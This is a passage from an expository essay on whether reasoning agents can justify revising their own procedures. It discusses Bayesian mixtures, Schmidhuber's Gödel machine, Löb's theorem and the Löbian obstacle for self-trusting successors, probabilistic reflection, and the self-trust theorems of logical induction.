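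An agent could stop after a fixed amount of computation, but it would then have an ordinary computable predictor, with some pattern it can never learn. Sterkenburg adds that the ideal gives the agent little help in choosing where to stop or what to run. Solomonoff's prior comes in infinitely many versions, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and every computable method approximates at least one of them. An agent that replaces one approximation with another therefore needs a further reason to think the new one is better. Sterkenburg recommends thinking about which assumptions suit the problem.

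### Running costs and latecomers

A long list of predictors reduces accuracy only slightly but requires much more computation. About a trillion patterns repeat every 40 flips. An agent that weighted them all equally would lose only 40 bits relative to the right one, but it would have to consult a trillion predictors before the first flip. Doubling a list of equally weighted predictors adds 1 bit to the limit on regret and doubles the work. Van Erven and colleagues' algorithm, for example, takes time proportional to the number of predictors multiplied by the number of outcomes. An agent with limited time has to leave most candidates out, and it can't tell from the weights whether one of those would have predicted better.

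Some predictors are missing from a mixture because nobody has thought of them yet. Thinking of one later is a case of awareness growth. *Peirce in the Machine* (2024) argues that Bayesian averaging doesn't address where hypotheses come from, but averaging can still include new ones once someone has thought of them. Mourtada and Maillard treat a new predictor as if it had made the same predictions as the mixture on all earlier outcomes, so its past record neither helps nor harms it. Suppose an agent has only the predictor that treats all biases as equally likely, and thinks of the alternating predictor after 100 alternating flips. Under one of Mourtada and Maillard's rules, the alternating predictor starts with 1/101 of the weight of the original predictor and has the larger weight after seven more alternating flips. Over the next 900 flips, the agent loses at most about 10 bits relative to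 the alternating predictor.

Mourtada and Maillard's rule gives alternation no credit for the first 100 flips, whereas an agent that went back to its ur-prior would count them. Like Weinstein's α-rejection plan, the rule therefore protects the agent from ideas tailored to fit old data. The rule makes it safer to admit a new predictor, but someone still has to invent it and decide to admit it.

### Which changes a mixture can absorb

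A mixture can accommodate a change of prior, model, learning rate or update rule because it uses only each candidate's predictions, not the reasoning behind them. This works only if the mixture already includes the alternative, the agent has the resources to run it, and the candidates disagree about something the agent will observe. The last condition fails for Meacham's scientist, who moved credence from a simpler theory to a more unifying one that fitted the evidence equally well. If two theories give the same probability to every observation, the ratio of their weights never changes, so a new view of what makes a theory plausible has to come from outside the mixture.

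A mixture can't replace its own rule for combining predictors. An agent unsure whether to use an ordinary mixture or the switch distribution could give each a weight of 1/2 in a larger mixture and lose at most 1 bit relative to the better one. On the novel, that would have saved it nearly 40,000 bits. But the larger mixture also has a combining rule, and however many layers the agent adds, it has to run the outermost one without weighing it against anything else.

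## Can an agent prove that a new reasoner is trustworthy?

An agent that uses a mixture learns which of its procedures is better by running them side by side. An agent that could prove in advance that a change would help could make it immediately. It could even replace its rule for combining predictors, which a mixture keeps fixed. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

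### The Gödel machine

The machine begins with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, chooses the machine's actions. Meanwhile the proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs, typically giving shorter programs more of the running time. The proofs start from axioms that describe:

- how the hardware gets from one state to the next
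- which inputs count as rewards, and how much utility each computation or action uses up
- how the environment may respond to what the machine does
- arithmetic and probability theory
- the machine's own initial code
- the utility function it should maximise

The searcher can extend a proof only with a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying an inference rule, none of which can produce an invalid step. One instruction records part of the machine's current memory as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does.

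The searcher also writes candidate programs that would replace some or all of the machine's software. The machine runs a candidate when it has proved that, at some time t in the near future,

u(switch to the candidate at t) > u(keep running the present code at t)

where u is the expected utility from then on. The present code would go on looking for other candidates, so the right-hand side already includes whatever the machine could gain by waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", which means that making it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent.

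Some rewrites are easy to justify. Suppose the problem solver needs a million steps to set itself up, during which it earns nothing, and the axioms imply that pressing a lever earns a reward of 1 at every step. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber argues that people couldn't do much about such improvements either, but people often adopt methods without a proof because the methods have worked well before. The machine can also use a method's record, but only as its axioms about the environment allow, so those axioms constrain it much as a prior constrains a Bayesian.

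Changes to the proof searcher are harder to approve. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds sooner are good, and the machine will make those rewrites because it has proved that they are good. To count on them now, it must establish that whatever it proves later will be true.

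### Löb's theorem

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 severely limits this kind of knowledge. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that includes basic arithmetic. Since proofs can be coded as numbers, T can express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any sentence. One might expect T to prove □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", whatever φ is. According to Löb's theorem, it does so only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

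if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which a technique of Kurt Gödel's makes possible. L is equivalent to □L → φ, or in words, "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L.
2. T can check its own proofs, so if it proves L, it also proves □L.
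3. Putting these together, T proves φ. So □L implies □φ.
4. By assumption, □φ implies φ. So □L implies φ.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and φ follows by step 4.

If φ is the sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system that proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ would prove every sentence, true or false.

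The difficulty remains for real machines, which have limited memory and time. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what the theorem means for agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T, but finds proofs faster. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove, for every action b,

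successor does b → □Safe(b)

To approve the successor by its own rule, it has to prove

successor does b → Safe(b)

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), meaning that if action b is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If it proved the step for every action the plant allows, it could prove that all of them are safe, including opening the wrong valve and flooding the building. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, the parent can't prove that following its rule is safe, even though it can prove that its successor will follow the same rule.

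The parent could avoid the missing step by working out what the successor will do in each situation and checking every action itself. But then it would have little use for the successor. *Vingean reflection*, an article on reasoning about systems whose exact outputs one can't predict, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to think it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. In work on tiling, a parent likewise refers to its successor's actions only in general terms, such as "every action that the successor takes". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, published a report on the problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the problem matters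 because agents that can improve themselves may come to far surpass human intelligence.

The obstacle also affects an agent that doesn't change itself, because its plans depend on what it will prove later. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should believe that its continued existence is valuable. A Gödel machine faces this difficulty on both sides of its inequality. It can still approve a rewrite when it can calculate what the new program will do, as in the lever example. If its axioms are true, the obstacle won't lead it to make bad rewrites, but it may prevent it from making good ones.

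### Successors with weaker systems

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same about T₁, and so on. If the parent uses T₁ and the successor uses T₀, the missing step is one of the parent's axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since those axioms are about what T₀ proves, not what T₁ proves.

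The problem arises when the successor has to approve a successor of its own. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The eleventh agent in the line uses T₀ and can't approve another like itself. Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays this. An agent whose system combined all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on could approve a successor that used any one of them, but it would have to choose a particular one. If it chose the millionth, the line would end about a million approvals later. Logicians have defined much longer hierarchies, but every descending path through them is finite.

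The agent also loses mathematical ability with each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut the heads in. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights, because it can show that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height, and it has the axiom that those proofs are right. An agent that replaced T₁ with T₀ could therefore no longer prove that the player always wins.

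### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a way to approve successors indefinitely without falling below a fixed level of strength. One way to loosen the standard fails because it would let the agent open any valve. It counts an action as acceptable if the action is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The missing step is then true by definition, since anything T proves acceptable is acceptable. But T can prove that step for every action, so by Löb's theorem it can prove every action acceptable.

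Another idea is to use an endless series of new systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all built alike on Peano arithmetic. Each has an axiom that whatever the next system proves is true, and none has such an axiom about itself. But because the systems are alike, adding 1 to every index turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it can prove that if T₀ proves φ, then T₁ proves φ, and by T₀'s axiom φ is true. T₀ therefore proves that whatever it proves is true, which makes it inconsistent.

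Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this series by adding a condition. System n asserts that what the next system proves is true only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, every number meets the condition, and T₀ can prove this for any particular number by calculation. An agent can therefore approve a successor, which can approve another, without end. But T₀ could turn all its proofs into proofs in T₁ only if it could prove that every number meets the condition, and Peano arithmetic is too weak to prove that.

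However, T₀ leads to a false belief, assuming that ZF is consistent. T₀ proves that if every number met the condition, T₀ could prove itself trustworthy and so derive a contradiction. It therefore proves that some number fails the condition, and hence that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that reasoned with T₀ would be convinced that standard mathematics contains a contradiction, but would never find one, however many numbers it checked.

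Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction uses a single system with an unspecified number k. One of its axioms is that if k is above 0 and the system proves a statement, then the statement is true with k − 1 in place of k. If a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, provided k is above 0.

Someone reasoning from outside the system can show that everything it proves is true, however large k is. If k is 0, the special axiom is trivially true, so everything the system proves is true. If everything it proves is true when k is 7, the axiom is also true when k is 8, and so is everything that follows from it. The same argument leads from each number to the next. Someone who wants a guarantee for 1,000 steps can therefore take k to be 1,000 and rely on what the agent has proved. The agent itself can't do this because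 it doesn't know how large k is, and it is unclear what k would stand for in its view of the world.

These constructions show that an agent can approve successors of equal strength without contradicting itself. But neither gives an agent beliefs a designer would want it to have, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered them as technical results, not designs.

The mathematician Nik Weaver, in a paper from the same year, replaced truth with being entitled to assert something. Such a system can in effect verify its own soundness, but it gives up the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not, much as an intuitionist gives up the law of excluded middle.

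### Probabilities instead of proofs

All these agents deal in certainties. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences could know more about itself. Their starting point was a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, by which no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports their finding that such a language can nevertheless contain its own probability function. If P(φ) is the probability the reasoner gives to φ, and P('φ') is the expression it uses to talk about that probability, then for all fractions a and b,

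if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

If a probability that the reasoner assigns lies strictly between two fractions, the reasoner is certain that it does. It can determine its own probabilities to any precision, but not always exactly.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reasoner gave it a probability of 29 per cent, it would have to be certain that the sentence was true. If it gave 31 per cent, it would have to be certain that the sentence was false. The only stable answer is exactly 30 per cent. The reasoner can be sure that the figure is between 29.99 and 30.01, but not whether it is below 30. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is.

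This slight vagueness is enough to block Löb's argument. Step 2 of the proof requires that whenever T proves a statement, T also proves that it has done so. Suppose we replace "T proves L" with "the reasoner gives L a probability of at least 0.9". A reasoner that does so may be certain only that the probability is at least 0.8999. Step 2 requires it to be certain that the probability is at least 0.9, so the argument can't continue.

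Löb's theorem itself fails for such a reasoner, not just its usual proof. Let F be a contradiction. The reasoner can prove that F is false, and if it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives F a probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if I give F a probability of at least 0.9, then F is true", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the reasoner would then have to prove F, which it doesn't. A consistent proof-based system can't similarly prove that it will never prove a contradiction.

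A probabilistic parent might therefore be able to trust an identical successor to within a small margin of error. The sum of these margins can stay small over many generations. If the margin is 0.0005 for the first successor and halves each time, the total stays below 0.001.

Nobody had built such an agent when the result appeared, and Yudkowsky warned that the result did not yet resolve the obstacle. The proof shows that a suitable probability function exists but gives no way to compute it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, by Sam Eisenstat and a co-author, later described a function that a program can approximate more closely the longer it runs. The paper calls this method "technical and not fundamental" because it works by keeping the underlying theory from proving much about the function.

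The reasoner also can't believe that it has the property that makes it trustworthy. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a reasoner obeying the principle above must assign probability zero to the claim that its own probabilities are coherent and obey a matching principle stated in its own language. This rules out the researchers' hope that such a reasoner could start with a little confidence in its own reliability and build on it by conditioning, because conditioning never raises a credence from zero. A weaker principle might still be possible.

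### Leaving the top level fixed

It is unclear how much of this matters for real systems. People make useful predictions about their own future reasoning without first proving it sound, and programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no general method works for all of them. Systems that edit their own code can test changes instead of proving them useful. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a MIRI researcher accepted that practical advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based", but studied logic because any general AI will have to manage uncertainty about things it hasn't had time to deduce. Another defence of the research is that an agent that modifies itself a billion times needs far more confidence in each change than ordinary judgement provides. If each change had a one in a million chance of doing serious harm,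 one should expect about 1,000 harmful changes in a billion.

A more specific objection is that an agent can get that confidence without vouching for its own logic. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests accepting a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes, as long as the rest can become very powerful. This might make it easier to show that the resulting AI has the properties its designers want.

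In the chemical plant, the fixed part could be a program that checks proofs in T. Every agent in the line may act only when the checker has accepted a proof that the act is safe, and may build only successors that have the same checker and obey the same rule. A parent can confirm this by reading a successor's code, without knowing whether T's proofs are true. The rule can therefore pass through any number of generations without weakening. The parent builds the successor because the rule permits it, without having proved that the successor will be safe. The designers conclude that it will be, because they trust T.

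*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), a paper on programming languages, describes a small system of this kind. The system is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which the code at each level can modify the interpreter that runs it, one level up. Whoever proposes a modification, whether a person or a language model, must supply a proof that it meets a stated condition. A small trusted program checks the proof before the change takes effect. In the main example, the condition is that a change may give meaning to new expressions but must leave existing behaviour unchanged.

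| Proposed change | Effect on (+ 1 2) | Effect on (2 3 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a number in first place as an instruction to multiply | Still 3 | Becomes 24 | Accepted |
| Double every numerical result | Becomes 6 | None | Rejected |

The conditions can change too, but only by passing the check one level up. Amin notes that language models can now propose modifications along with their proofs, which makes the approach more practical than it was for earlier self-modifying systems. The obstacle doesn't arise because the proofs are about how programs behave, not whether the checker's logic is sound. The checker stays outside the system it protects, like the outermost rule of a mixture. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and check are impossible in principle.

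A fixed checker may well be enough for an agent that only needs faster algorithms or better predictors, but it prevents the agent from improving the checker's logic. An agent whose checker accepts only proofs in Peano arithmetic can study stronger axioms and see that they would settle the hydra game for every height, but it can't act on that result. It also can't use the stronger axioms to overrule a wrong axiom it holds about the plant.

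The agent can't justify the improvement by proof, even if the checker is open to change. Suppose it wants to replace T with a stronger system that adds new axioms to T. If it could prove in T that whatever the stronger system proves is true, it would also have proved this of T, since every proof in T is a proof in the stronger system. By Löb's theorem, T would then be inconsistent. Mathematicians who accept that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true didn't derive this from Peano arithmetic, and an agent that wanted to follow them would also need some reason other than a proof in its current system.

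## Does a logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs license a change of procedure?

An agent may expect a new reasoner's beliefs to be more accurate than its own even if it can't prove the reasoner trustworthy. Similarly, people halfway through a long calculation often expect to know more when they finish. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning about mathematical facts that one hasn't had time to work out, makes this kind of self-trust precise. An agent that can trust its future beliefs might seem able to trust a new way of forming beliefs too.

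### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their future selves as experts. If cr₀ is an agent's credence now and cr₁ is its credence at some later time, his principle of Reflection requires that

cr₀(A | cr₁(A) = r) = r

It follows that the agent's present credence should equal the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In the icy road example, the agent's credence in a late bus is 1/5. It has a 1/5 chance of seeing ice, which would raise that credence to 1/2, and a 4/5 chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 1/8. The weighted average is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 1/5, which equals its present credence.

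An agent that expects its judgement or memory to fail should not follow the reflection principle. Briggs (2009) collects examples in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, by David Christensen, a person is about to take LSQ, a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require the person to be 99 per cent confident of this already. In another, by William Talbott, someone eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require them to lower their credence that they are eating spaghetti to 10 per cent during the meal.

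Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens, but the comparison doesn't fit one of Briggs's own examples. In it, an agnostic considers studying at a university where all the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. The agnostic expects to absorb this view and end up 90 per cent confident that God exists. The student's inference procedure would change, and the student might make no mistakes by the university's standards, but enrolling is still not evidence that God exists.

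Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone is certain that they can't fly and thinks they are as likely as not to take the drug LSQ. They accept an even bet of 49.5 cents that they will take it. If they do, the drug will make them confident enough that they can fly to pay 99 cents for a bet that pays $1 if they can. They lose 49.5 cents whether or not they take the drug. Briggs argues that this loss reveals only self-doubt, whereas a Dutch book against someone who plans not to conditionalize reveals real incoherence. On Briggs's view, an agent must obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Spohn (2023) similarly limits the principle to cases where the later self is better informed.

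An agent that plans to change its procedure therefore can't appeal to Reflection unless it already has reason to approve of the new procedure. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) makes this explicit in its version of the principle, which requires an agent's credences to equal the average of the credences that its endorsed update rule will produce. If they don't match, the agent could change its credences or stop endorsing the rule, and the principle doesn't determine which.

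### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies reasoners that change their beliefs by thinking for longer. It treats each mathematical sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a credence of 0.5 that a certain digit of π is even means a price of 50 cents.

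A slow prover, which the paper calls a deductive process, adds to a list of proved sentences each day. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders try to profit from the reasoner's prices for sentences before the prover proves or disproves them. Each trader decides what to buy and sell based on the day's number and all the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

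To judge a trader's performance, one values its shares in every world that is still plausible. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels follow the rules for words such as "and" and "not" and it labels everything proved so far true. A trader exploits the reasoner if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible at the time, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. Suppose a reasoner leaves the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover reaches the sentence on day 100, the trader never risks more than about $50, and it then gains 50 cents a day without limit.

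A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This requirement is weaker than immunity to every Dutch book, which no limited reasoner could achieve, because anyone who knew a theorem it didn't know could take money from it. A logical inductor may lose money to a trader for a while, as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. It works from a fixed list of all the efficient traders, and on day n it considers the first n.

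1. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks each copy's trades so that it can never lose more than its budget.
2. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
3. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

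Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. The large trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it cannot exploit the reasoner. No trader on the list can either, because the large trader contains a fixed share of each one's bets and would also exploit the reasoner if any of them did.

The resulting credences are often reasonable long before the prover can settle the question. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. A logical inductor eventually learns to be confident by day n that the output for input n will be one of the three, even if the prover won't finish checking that case for centuries. If it has no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, its credence that a given distant digit is 7 approaches 10 per cent.

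### The self-trust theorems

Four of the paper's theorems describe what an inductor expects of its own later beliefs. Pₙ(φ) is its credence in the sentence φ on day n, and Eₙ(X) is its estimate on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1. f(n) is a later day, chosen by any rule that isn't too hard to compute. An efficient program can list the sentences φₙ and quantities Xₙ, one of each per day. ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows, and ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero.

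| Theorem | Statement |
|---|---|
| Expected future expectations | Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ)) |
| No expected net update | Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) |
| No expected net update under conditionals | Eₙ(Xₙ × w) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ) × w) |
| Self-trust | Eₙ(φₙ × s) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(s) |

The first two are versions, for quantities and for sentences, of the averaging rule that follows from Reflection. A trader's strategy illustrates why they should hold. Suppose the price of φ is 60 cents, but the inductor expects it to be 70 cents on day f(n). The trader buys a share for 60 cents and sells, for 70 cents, a promise to pay the share's price on that day. When the day comes, it sells the share and uses the money to keep the promise. It makes 10 cents whatever the later price is, and it could repeat the trade if such gaps kept appearing.

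In the third theorem, w is a weight between 0 and 1 that can depend on the inductor's prices up to day f(n). If w is 1 when the later estimate of X is clearly above 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the theorem covers only the cases in which the inductor will later estimate X above 0.7. In those cases, its present estimate of X agrees with the estimate it expects to have later.

In the fourth, φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and s is a weight that singles out the cases in which the later credence in φₙ will be above pₙ. Roughly, the inductor's current credence in a sentence, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if it currently thinks the sentence unlikely. The theorem constrains the inductor little when it thinks such a change of mind almost impossible, because both sides of the inequality are then close to zero and the permitted error may be larger than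 either.

The weight s has to rise gradually because of sentences such as "My credence in this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5." If the later credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false. A strict version of self-trust would require the inductor, on the supposition that its later credence will be at least 0.5, to have a credence of at least 0.5 in a sentence that the supposition refutes. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sharp test "is x above p?" with

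s = 0 if x ≤ p, (x − p)/δ if x is between p and p + δ, and 1 if x ≥ p + δ

where δ is a small positive number. An inductor's later credence in this sentence ends up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Suppose it will be either 0.4999, which makes the sentence true, or 0.5001, which makes it false. With p = 0.49 and δ = 0.005, both cases count fully, and a present credence of about 0.5 satisfies the theorem. With p = 0.5, only the second case counts, and its weight is just 0.0001/0.005 = 0.02. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still think that it knows better than its later self about a paradox.

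This self-trust closely resembles the total trust that Dorst and colleagues require of an expert, with the inductor's later self as the expert. The third theorem extends self-trust from sentences to quantities, which matters because trust in an expert's probabilities alone wasn't enough to make deferring worthwhile. Apart from the softened threshold, an inductor comes close to meeting the total trust condition as n grows, for any questions that an efficient program can list.

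### Trusting a stronger theory

An inductor can also come to trust theories that go beyond its own axioms. Let S be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then

Pₙ(no proof in S of at most f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction) ≈ 1

An inductor whose prover works in Peano arithmetic can thus become confident that standard set theory, a much stronger system, will produce no contradiction in any proof of that length. A reasoner that assumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would reach the same conclusion, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories before anyone refutes them. If an efficient program lists such theories, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth one is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradiction is far too long for the prover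 to have found by then.

Because of Löb's theorem, the proof-based agent could approve a system weaker than its own but not an equal or stronger one. The inductor avoids this obstacle by relying only on high confidence about proofs of limited length. Its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

Confidence that a theory is consistent is enough for some purposes. Suppose set theory proves that a program will never open a valve, but the program does open it at step 1,000. Tracing those 1,000 steps would give a proof in set theory that the valve opens, so set theory would contain a contradiction. An inductor that expects no contradiction of that length can therefore rely on the original proof for at least that many steps. But a consistent theory may still be wrong about other things. If Peano arithmetic is consistent,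 then so is the theory that adds to it the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find one, although it never will. An inductor comes to trust that this theory is consistent, just as it does with set theory, so it needs some other reason to choose between them.

### Later states of the same algorithm

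The self-trust theorems concern later credences that come from the same algorithm as the present ones. They support replacing that algorithm in one kind of case, where a new program would give the agent today the credences its present algorithm would reach on day f(n). If the agent can verify this by reading the code, it has the same reason to trust the new program as to trust its later self. An inductor can therefore approve a faster copy of itself, at least in the long run, which the proof-based parent in the chemical plant couldn't do.

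The theorems don't apply to a program that reasons differently, but an inductor can still learn to trust such a program from its record. If nine in ten of a tool's answers to arithmetical questions turn out to be right, and no efficient method can pick out the wrong ones, the inductor's credence in each new answer will approach 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a similar process to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them, after checking enough of those results. This trust comes from evidence about the tool, and the inductor can use the tool's answers without giving up its own algorithm.

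The theorems also assume that nobody tampers with the inductor. "My credence on day f(n)" refers to the output of a mathematical function, which is as fixed as the seventh digit of π. If someone tampers with the machine before that day, the machine may output something else. The theorems don't imply that the inductor will trust that output, so an inductor that expects tampering is in the same position as the person about to take LSQ.

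### No limit on the wait

An agent deciding today whether to change its procedure needs to know how good its credences are today. The theorems describe only what happens as the number of days grows without limit, and no program can work out how long convergence will take. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which the inductor's credence would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were provable. One could then search for a proof of the sentence while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the credence was ever outside the margin after the named day. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable sentence, and the check would eventually find a credence outside the margin for any unprovable one, because the inductor's credence in it converges to something below 1. This procedure would decide which sentences are provable,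 which no program can do in general.

The criterion doesn't constrain a reasoner's credences on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its credences are changed on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore have a credence of 0.5 in every sentence for its first million days and still meet the criterion. Even a reasoner that is learning may be badly incoherent early on. In an example from the paper, the reasoner has a credence of 0.12 on day 17 that two sentences are both true, but only 0.01 that the second one is.

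Time is also the main thing an inductor could gain by changing its procedure. If a rival program is efficient, some trader on the list can bet on the rival's answers whenever they differ from the inductor's prices. That trader can't keep making money from the rival's advantage forever, so in the long run the inductor has little reason to switch. Before then, the rival might be much better, and the agent can't use the self-trust theorems to find out whether it is.

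### Do the traders already revise the procedure?

One could reply that a logical inductor doesn't need to replace its procedure, because it revises its procedure all the time. Each trader uses a small method of reasoning. One might bet that a program's outputs will keep following a pattern, and another that one in ten digits of π is a 7. As some traders gain money and others use up their budgets, the methods that influence the prices change. After a thousand days, the inductor may handle a question in a way it couldn't on the first day.

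The traders are more flexible than the predictors in a mixture because a trader doesn't need to predict which sentences are true. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy both and be guaranteed $1, whatever the sentence means. Through many such trades, the inductor can correct faults in its reasoning even when no complete rival theory has exposed them.

However, all this happens under a fixed rule. The list of traders, their weights and the method of setting prices never change, just as the outermost rule of a mixture never changes. Suppose an agent realises that the trillionth trader on its list would be very good at the agent's current problems. The algorithm will not use that trader until day one trillion, and will then give it a weight of less than 2^(−1,000,000,000,000). Moving the trader to the top of the list would be a great improvement, but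 the algorithm has no step for doing so.

The algorithm also has no way to select which questions to work on, and an agent can't direct it to a particular one, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program might direct the computing, using an inductor to estimate which facts are related, but they describe the idea as speculative. Such a program would have to determine when more computing is worthwhile, which the self-trust theorems don't cover.

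### The limit is not a logical inductor

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges to a final value. Together, these limiting credences obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. No computer could calculate them all. Surprisingly, a reasoner that had them from the first day and never changed them would not be a logical inductor.

The reason resembles Putnam's argument that every computable predictor has a pattern it can't learn. The argument uses a series of sentences for which the axioms allow every combination of truth values. A trader uses the fixed prices to pick an answer to the first sentence, true or false, that has a probability of at most 1/2. It then picks an answer to the second such that the two together have a probability of at most 1/4, and so on. It buys one share in each of these combinations, for a total of at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8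 + … = $1. The prover never rules out the world in which all the chosen answers are right, where every share is worth $1, so the trader's possible winnings have no limit. A full proof also has to make the trader's choices vary continuously with the prices. An ordinary inductor can't be exploited this way because its prices respond to the trader's purchases.

Some readers find this troubling, since it seems that a good reasoner should be moving towards a state that is itself rational. Demski considers it puzzling but far from damning. He points out that inductors do make progress in another sense, because they eventually trust their future opinions more than their present ones. He also recalls unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that unchanging credences can satisfy. As Demski remembers the result, the same reasoners satisfy both criteria if a reasoner must succeed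 whatever the prover proves. The choice between the criteria would then matter only for reasoners designed with a particular prover in mind.

Even so, the result makes the criterion a poor test for choosing between procedures. An agent offered the limiting credences would stop being a logical inductor if it accepted them, yet it would have an excellent reason to accept, since they would immediately give it the right answer to every question its axioms can settle.

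## Should an agent stay bound by a prior it has since rejected?

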